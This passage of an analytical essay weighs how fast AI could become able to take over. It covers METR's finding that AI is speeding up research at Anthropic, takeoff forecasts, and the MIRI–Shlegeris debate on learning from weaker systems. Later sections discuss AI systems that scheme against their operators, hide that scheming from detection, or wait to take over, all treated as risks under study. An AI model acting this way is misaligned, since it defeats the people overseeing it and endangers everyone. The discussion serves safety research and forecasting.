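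Some early evidence suggests that thinking can replace some experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 look for improvements at four levels of effort. At the highest level, the model had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. The more it thought, the more computing power its improvements were worth. However, a small set of research tasks can't show how far thinking could replace experiments in training the largest models.

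### The fast-takeoff dilemma

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives a different reason to expect that a takeoff through new physical technology would be slow. He argues that great intelligence gives little advantage if the remaining problems are easy, because ordinary researchers would solve them almost as quickly. If the problems are hard, intelligence gives a large advantage, but solving them also requires slow experiments. A brilliant chemist, for example, still has to synthesise a drug and wait for trial results.

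Luuk illustrates this with a simulated researcher who tests ideas one at a time. There are 100 possibly useful ideas, and some versions of the simulation add several hundred useless ones. The researcher can test some ideas only after others have succeeded. An ordinary researcher picks the best available idea 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while a superintelligent one picks the best idea 90% of the time. Each test takes one unit of time in a digital field and 100 in a physical one.

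| Version | Ordinary researcher's time | Superintelligent researcher's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge already available, three useless ideas for each real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital field, little known, nine useless ideas for each real one | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Physical field, little known, nine useless ideas for each real one | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

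In the first two rows, the harder problem raises the advantage of superintelligence from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because the ordinary researcher gets slower. In the physical field, even a researcher who always picks the best idea needs 902 units of time.

The advantage can't exceed nine because Luuk chose 10% and 90%. When useful ideas are very rare, random choices almost never succeed, so the advantage approaches 90 divided by 10. Against a researcher who picks the best idea only 0.9% of the time, the limit would be 100. At that rate, the simulated advantage in the physical field was 55. Nobody knows how often human scientists pick the best idea.

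The simulation also leaves out several ways a superintelligent system might save time. The simulated system can't run experiments in parallel or invent a faster test, and it learns about only one idea from each result. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, and that running many experiments at once doesn't shorten any of them. This is a good answer where each experiment depends on the result of the last, but a weaker one where researchers could test a thousand candidate materials in the same week. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

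A fixed delay also wouldn't keep progress slow for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a lag of a few years between an increase in AI research effort and the resulting technology. The lag would postpone, but not prevent, a decade containing a century's worth of progress.

Luuk's argument supports a long window less than it might seem. Luuk uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" to mean months to years, so Shlegeris's one or two years would count as slow. Luuk also makes an exception for digital fields, where tests are quick, and much of AI research is digital. An AI might also take over using existing weapons or infrastructure, without inventing anything. The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to advanced nanotechnology in a week, but it leaves open whether AI could become dangerous within a year.

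### Growth through chips and robots

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. He discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. He gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for far more data than a person, to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated.

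Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast used to be later. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him why fully automating remote work would take another 30 years. But 2040 is the date of only one milestone, so it doesn't determine how long the window would last. The window would already have been open for ten years by 2040 if AI became able to take over in 2030, but it could still be short if AI became able to do so only in 2039.

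Without a software explosion, AI could still speed up its own progress by earning money for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or more. Its owner can spend the profit on more chips, which run more AI workers and train better ones. In the past, doubling investment in chips has led to about five times as much computing power, because the technology also improved. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than that for the software loop.

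Robots could extend the growth to the physical economy. Today, investors can double the number of factories but not the number of workers, so output doesn't double. If robots can do the work and build the factories that make more robots, the workforce and the factories can both double. Converted car factories might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. According to 80,000 Hours, a standard growth model predicts growth of 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. The pace of growth depends on how quickly robots can build everything needed to make more robots, including chip factories and power plants.

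80,000 Hours reports that people who expect these loops to dominate predict a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. Their main example is GATE, an economic model that Erdil helped to build at Epoch. The model starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. With the default settings, world output doubles within five years. After 15 years, it is 30 times larger and growing by 50% a year, which means it still takes about 20 months to double. The window could therefore last longer than 15 years if it closes only when the economy doubles every month.

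A shortage of chips would slow progress further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 45% more slowly. The calculation includes chips and human researchers but not AI researchers, who might offset some of the slowdown.

Slow growth could also end in a fast takeoff. 80,000 Hours thinks AI progress will quite likely slow after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to expand, while AI remains useful but unable to plan over long periods. Researchers might then remove the last obstacles in the 2030s and start a software explosion. Most of the extra years would come before the most dangerous stage, so society would have longer to prepare, but the takeoff might happen in a world with more robots and more intense conflict.

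In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes a slow takeoff in which AI must automate the physical production of chips and data centres before progress can accelerate sharply. Even this slow takeoff makes the world unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all.

### Adoption over decades

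Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts account of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that both of them checked in draft, describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Progress at the early stages depends on lessons from the later ones, so developers can't finish the work in a laboratory.

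AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human player after about three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken two decades, because the company has to test each version on real roads. A product can also do well in development and then fail in use. Epic, a software company, made a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals adopted it. Even when people adopt a technology quickly, they may not use it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

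Surveys suggest that many AI researchers also expect a long delay between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, which would explain only part of the 69-year gap. The survey is old for this field, and its forecasts were much earlier than those in the previous survey.

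Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to doubt a takeover. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at some important tasks, such as predicting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They also argue that an intelligent AI need not be powerful, because companies can limit what it is allowed to do, monitor it and keep people in charge. They expect market pressure to encourage these controls, since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. The controls are partly a recommendation, so the forecast depends on people following it.

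Slow adoption is better evidence about when the window ends than about when it starts. An AI in a data centre might practise writing software or breaking into computers, much as AlphaZero practised chess, before hospitals or law firms adopt it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could leave people very little chance of controlling it. He gives a one-in-three chance that, unless development slows, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happened while most companies were still learning to use AI, slow adoption would not have protected people.

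### How dangerous the long wait would be

Even a low state hazard adds up over 15 years. At a constant 0.005 a month, the chance of takeover in that time is 59%, and at 0.0005 a month it is about 9%.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the hazard stays low because AI never gets enough power, so the window might never open. People would have to keep limiting AI for decades, even when a rival company or country could gain by relaxing its controls.

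Growth through chips and robots probably makes the hazard rise over time. Each robot-run factory would make AI less dependent on people, which would weaken its reason not to harm them. In GATE's default run, there are 500 billion AI workers by year 15, about 60 for every person alive today. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control little by little, as the most concerning risk of a slower takeoff.

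If a shortage of experiments holds AI back, the danger depends on where progress stalls. If it stalls just below the ability to take over, people would have years to study nearly dangerous systems before the window opened. They would have the same years of study if it stalls just above, but with a risk of takeover in each year. We can't tell these cases apart using evidence about σ, because it concerns how fast AI improves, not how capable an AI must be to take over.

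## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Estimates of the window's length rest mostly on models of how AI research might speed up. Direct evidence of how much it has sped up is scarce because the relevant data are internal to AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its August risk rating, look unusually closely at its data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the speedup came from work done by AI.

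### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

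The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Most of the tests have a clear goal and a checkable answer. The two indexes can give different estimates of how fast a model has advanced. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more autonomous tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research.

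According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, the models would have made nearly two years' worth of the earlier progress in one year.

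The confidence interval reflects only the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. When METR changed the method, for instance by estimating the tests' difficulty differently, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

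METR's overall estimate is a little less precise than the 1.9 figure. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

Unreleased models make a difference to this judgement. Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.)

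### How much of the speedup is due to AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI labour. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, apparently because developers had begun to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have found this better training method without any help from AI.

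METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

In the interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and getting the experiment to run used to take a day or two, so many ideas weren't worth trying. Now AI does that work, and the researcher tries more ideas. Others use AI to monitor experiments or make measurements that used to require too much effort. Some give AI agents ten ideas at a time to build and test.

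Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it. If AI accounts for 80% of that extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old rate. The result depends on both inputs, and neither is firm.

| Speed of progress, compared with before | If AI accounts for 50% of the extra | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
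| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure much better than the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic left in the trend in internal models' scores but removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, the main inputs to Anthropic's research, the evidence behind METR's confidence about training compute, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and part of the evidence on AI's contribution. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

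METR's access makes its guess more informative than an outsider's, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence is therefore probably suggestive but not decisive.

An earlier case shows how much a redaction can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. According to the paper, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

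A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by October.

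### Why 1.7 times the progress takes more than 1.7 times the labour

Cotra gives two reasons why making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would not make AI progress 1.7 times as fast. First, AI also improves because companies train it with more computing power, and that source of progress doesn't speed up when researchers do. Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra labour produces a less than proportional gain in software.

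If software and computing power each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast (half of 1 plus half of 2.4 is 1.7). If labour and chips for experiments also matter equally to software research, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving software 2.4 times as fast takes 2.4², or nearly six, times as much labour. If staff were only 1.7 times as productive, software would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be only 15% faster.

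Cotra starts from a doubling in the pace of AI progress and infers a labour gain of roughly four to nine times. The true figure should be higher by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human staff still grows at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to sustain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a gain of about ten times, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, though with a good deal of uncertainty.

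Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close. But the match would have limited value if the self-reports are unreliable, and there is reason to think they are.

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge productivity gains from AI. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

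If METR's guess is right, it counts against the strictest view of the experiment bottleneck, that more labour on the same chips adds nothing. Even under Amdahl's law, if chips and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of software research, which is too little for a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress. But this argument depends on the 80% figure being right, and AI may also have helped by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

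### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. All of them now think the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

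METR's report was their largest single reason. They used six methods to turn it and related data into dates.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
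| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The fourth method gives two dates because its result depends on the assumed starting point. The date is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI did almost none of the research a year earlier and the whole speedup has come since.

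The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Nearly all of them use data from one company, and several use the same index or the same staff reports, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. Three of the extrapolations also ignore further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make any date based on their reports too early.

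The last method needs the most care, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The matching runs are therefore a small and unusual group, in which AI tends to be very good at research already. In the median run, it has the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

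A result so unlikely under a model is evidence against the model, but also a reason to recheck the result. Lifland and colleagues mostly treat it as evidence against the model. They tried several changes to the model's values and structure but could not settle on an explanation. Until they do, it is hard to know how far to trust the model's predictions about what happens after SAR.

### What Christiano now expects

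Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, said in Patel's interview of 16 November 2026 that there was a severe risk of takeover "even over the next 6-12 months". He put the risk for the coming year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

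He worries that the feedback loop in AI research will push AI beyond human control. He also doubts that companies could safely hold back a very powerful system, because their security is too weak to prevent its theft. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

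His numbers imply that superintelligence would be very dangerous if it came this soon. He gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace. If takeover could happen only through superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover that year would mean that close to a third of the cases where it arrives end in takeover before the year is out. The implied danger per case is even higher, because his figure for full speed is above 10% and a system that arrived in the eleventh month might not act until the following year.

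In 2018 Christiano expected years to pass between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI, with economic growth rising visibly along the way. By his definition, takeoff would be fast if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, without first doubling over four years. Takeoff could still be slow if factories and power plants took so long to build that the four-year doubling came first.

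Christiano already gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance in 2021, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. He also argued in the 2018 essay that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) objected that people who expected a slow takeoff usually put those effects further in the future. By late 2026, Christiano's dates were also close to the present. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same world as he would have in 2016.

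### Reasons for doubt

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's finding but thinks some people have overreacted to it. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He considers it realistic, but unlikely, that people will pass the point of no return during 2027. One of his reasons is that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating can change a predicted date by a lot.

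He also argues that the report should have surprised people less. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months, and six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Someone who already believed the companies would have had little reason to change their forecast in November.

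*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests more directly whether AI can do Epoch's own work. It uses tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges their work by the standard it applies to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, meaning their work met about two thirds of the requirements.

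Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

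These are weaknesses in research taste, which SAR needs and which the AI Futures Project's first method extrapolates. They are reasonably consistent with METR's findings, because AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and a researcher can work much faster with an assistant that codes brilliantly but has poor judgement. They are still a reason to doubt that rising test scores will lead to AI that can replace the researcher. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, so a failure in November 2026 is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in late 2027.

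AI's effect on the speed of AI research may become harder to measure as it becomes more important to know. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

*AI 2027* is another reason for caution. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's early predictions, it found that progress had been slower than predicted. The group now says that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario, in which the 1.7-fold speedup comes around April 2027. Both can be true, because the grading measured how far AI had come, while the new estimate measures how much AI is speeding up progress. But the group's dates were too early once, and it moved them later. It has now moved them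 more than a year earlier based on one report, so it may well have to revise them again.

### An earlier start, and a length nobody can read off

METR's finding makes an early start to the window more likely. If AI already speeds up AI research by 1.7 times, a company run largely by its own AI systems could be a year or two away. In such a company, many copies of one model would have the access and the numbers that a takeover might need. The finding does not show that the window has opened, because speeding up research under human direction is a different ability from overcoming the people who direct it. METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low.

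The new forecasts give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. SAR had not arrived by 10 November 2026, so they imply at least the same chance that the part of the window between SAR and TED-AI will last less than 14 months. But this estimate depends on the forecasters' models and judgement about what happens after SAR, and METR measured nothing beyond October 2026.

A single speedup figure is compatible with both an explosion and a stall. The AI Futures Project used values of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November, a rate at which AI's multiplier on progress doubles in about a year. If each later doubling took 30% less time than the one before, five doublings would take about 33 months. If each took 20% more, they would take about 89 months. The two paths are identical over the first year, so data from that year can't distinguish them. Cotra's estimate of superintelligence within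 a year also holds only if the acceleration compounds.

METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant finding for the window's length, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis. It also covers only one year and one company's research. When the window ends also depends on the world outside the company, where the signs are mixed. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled.

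## Does what is learned in the window still hold for stronger AI?

A longer window makes takeover less likely only if what people learn from weaker AI systems still holds for stronger ones. Gan assumes this in the main calculations, where each month of safety research lowers the hazard of every later system by the same factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the most important lessons will probably fail when people need them, however long people have had to learn. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued against this in 2025, in an exchange of comments under a MIRI essay.

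### The first critical try

MIRI's *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Much of its argument is that developers get today's AI to work by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again, which they can't do with a system whose failure would kill them. Their methods for giving AI the right goals therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a system could take over if it wanted to.

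MIRI thinks tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute for tests on an AI with a real chance to take over, because the two are in different situations. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even fairly dull people can behave well until an opportunity comes, and a superintelligence certainly could.

Developers might try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it could take over, and train it to decline. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds that this trains an AI weak enough to be fooled by fake weapons. A stronger AI that has built its own escape route knows in detail that the route is real. Developers might instead read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But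 the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they get stronger, and the first real test of that theory would come when an AI could actually take over.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so they could fix its software by radio. In November 1982, an update they sent to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up over 11 months in space. A vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions. The engineers also understood the physics of their probes far better than AI developers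 understand their models.

The probes show that careful tests can miss the one condition that matters. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, since Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the faulty update.

### The dragon and the two dozen changes

Yudkowsky denies that slow progress would remove the problem. In the comments, he imagines a city raising a dragon. People can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn down the city, and what they learned will have to hold for an animal they have never dealt with. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred, each with a different owner.

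Shlegeris's answer appears in the thread and, in part, in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects objections to Yudkowsky's view. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) He agrees that no test can remove all the risk, but argues that a difference between two situations doesn't in itself make failure likely. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He thinks anyone who expects the lessons to fail has to explain which difference would make them fail. Similarly, Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that people can learn nothing from earlier failures.

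Yudkowsky replied with an example. Suppose 24 things change between the situation in which people can survive a failure and the one in which they can't. People foresee 12 of them because weaker systems show early signs. They think of six more and recreate them in the laboratory. The last six surprise them and cause a third of their solutions to fail, and everyone dies.

The example depends on the solutions being separate and all necessary, as they would be if each prevented a different disaster. If they were instead monitors, any one of which could raise the alarm in time, it would be enough for two thirds of them to keep working.

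*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imagined dialogue about this argument, questions whether the changes are independent. If 24 independent changes each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%. By this method, someone could have "shown" that AI would never produce pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds and colours right all at once. In fact, AI gained these abilities together. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers of image generators could look at thousands of ugly hands and try again.

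Shlegeris also doubts that so much would change at once, because machine learning doesn't usually have many large jumps. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly calls the book's view too "binary" for a much more continuous world. A gradual change can still end in a sudden failure, as when the seals on the space shuttle Challenger got a little too cold and stopped holding back the hot gas. But this example shows only that such failures are possible, and MIRI's figure of 90% requires them to be likely.

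### Three years with human-level AI

The exchange began with a narrower disagreement about how quickly AI surpasses people at a task. MIRI had written that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any person. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Greenblatt objected that the claim had not been true of chess, essay writing or recognising dogs in pictures, and was true of Go only if one starts counting at the professional level. Another commenter, citing work by AI Impacts, thought AI typically crosses the range of human ability within ten years, and often within a few.

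Shlegeris thinks those few years matter a great deal. In his view, if AI about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security exists for several years before anything much stronger, superintelligence will arrive in a world very different from ours. A commenter on MIRI's side asked whether even three such years would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that they would make the risk much more complicated to analyse, and that after doing the analysis he found takeover three times less likely.

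Shlegeris gave no calculation, but his earlier comment gives his reasons. Human-level AI would make it obvious that AI was a very big deal, so it could serve as a warning about superintelligence. It could also do a lot of safety research. People could study it to learn when AI systems become seriously misaligned and test ways to prevent that. They could also use it to guard against stronger systems, or for jobs they would not trust a superintelligence to do. Human-level AI might be misaligned too, but he thinks people could probably keep it under control.

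How much people would have to learn to cut the risk of takeover threefold depends on the initial risk, which Shlegeris doesn't specify. With the hazard formula used earlier, lowering the chance of takeover from 90% to 30% means cutting the total hazard from 2.3 to 0.36, a factor of more than six. Lowering it from 30% to 10% means cutting the hazard by a factor of 3.4. At the speed of learning in Gan's model, the larger cut would need about 22 months of safety research and the smaller one about 14, if we ignore the danger that builds up in the meantime.

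The questioner's figure was also three years. Shlegeris's own median was about 18 months between broadly human-level AI and AI so superhuman that takeover becomes much harder to prevent, though he called this "a vibe rather than a precise position". On Gan's numbers, 18 months would be long enough for the smaller cut but not the larger one. Shlegeris put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%, so he did not think that a window makes people safe.

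### Two thresholds

Shlegeris's most developed argument distinguishes the level of ability at which AI systems begin to plot against the people who run them, which researchers call scheming, from the level at which they could succeed. He sees no strong reason for the two levels to be close together. For example, a single person is clever enough to plot against others but not to overpower humanity.

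**If plotting comes first,** people can catch AI systems plotting while the systems are still too weak to succeed. People then have plenty of time to change how they train the next system and check whether it plots too.

People can learn from AI plotting only while they can detect it. If AI systems above some level of ability can hide their intentions completely, systems just below that level would already be hard to catch. If developers change the training and stop seeing plots, they may have fixed the problem, or they may have made the AI slightly better at hiding it. MIRI warns that training against dangerous thoughts can drive them "underground". The time for learning therefore lasts from when AI starts plotting until it can conceal the plotting, and could end long before AI is able to take over.

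MIRI also points out that the first systems to cross a dangerous threshold tend to be bad at the new skill, so some people conclude that the skill is harmless. Plotting by a weak system is a useful warning only if people take it seriously.

**If AI becomes able to take over before it wants to,** it could help people align its successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing safety work to AI that is only slightly more capable than the work requires, since stronger systems are more dangerous. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that AI systems mostly won't plot until somewhat after they outperform top experts at almost everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also have enough time, perhaps six months to a year, and would successfully hand over the alignment work. He considered this the most likely route to a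 good outcome.

In this case people would learn little about plotting, because they would have no examples to study, and they would have to rely on very capable AIs to do the research instead. It would be hard to know that power really had come first, because an AI that has no wish to take over behaves just like one that is waiting for a better moment. People would be handing over the most important research on the assumption that they can tell which kind they have. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that the more of this research people leave to AI, the harder it is for them to check whether it is working.

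One MIRI commenter thought that Greenblatt's reasoning might be circular, because it uses well-aligned AI to solve alignment. Greenblatt answered that the initial problem is easier, because people would have to align only systems of about human ability, which lack the most frightening properties of a superintelligence. People could also test these systems and try again, as long as the systems weren't plotting. This argument seems right, but it depends entirely on that condition.

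If the first AI system that wants to take over is also able to, people would have had no earlier plots to learn from and very little time with strong systems that they could trust. This is the case in which MIRI's argument applies fully.

Existing estimates, which are guesses, put the two thresholds fairly close together. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* gives a 56% chance that plotting emerges without anyone trying to produce it. Most of that is the chance that it first emerges in AI at the level of a human professional (20%) or of the best humans (19%). Karnofsky argued that enough copies of an AI with roughly human ability could defeat humanity, so on these figures plotting would most likely begin around the time the window opens. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* estimates that,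 if people do almost nothing to reduce it, the risk from misalignment is about 5% for AI that makes AI research ten times as fast and 25% for AI that can do all of it.

### Why fast progress brings the thresholds together

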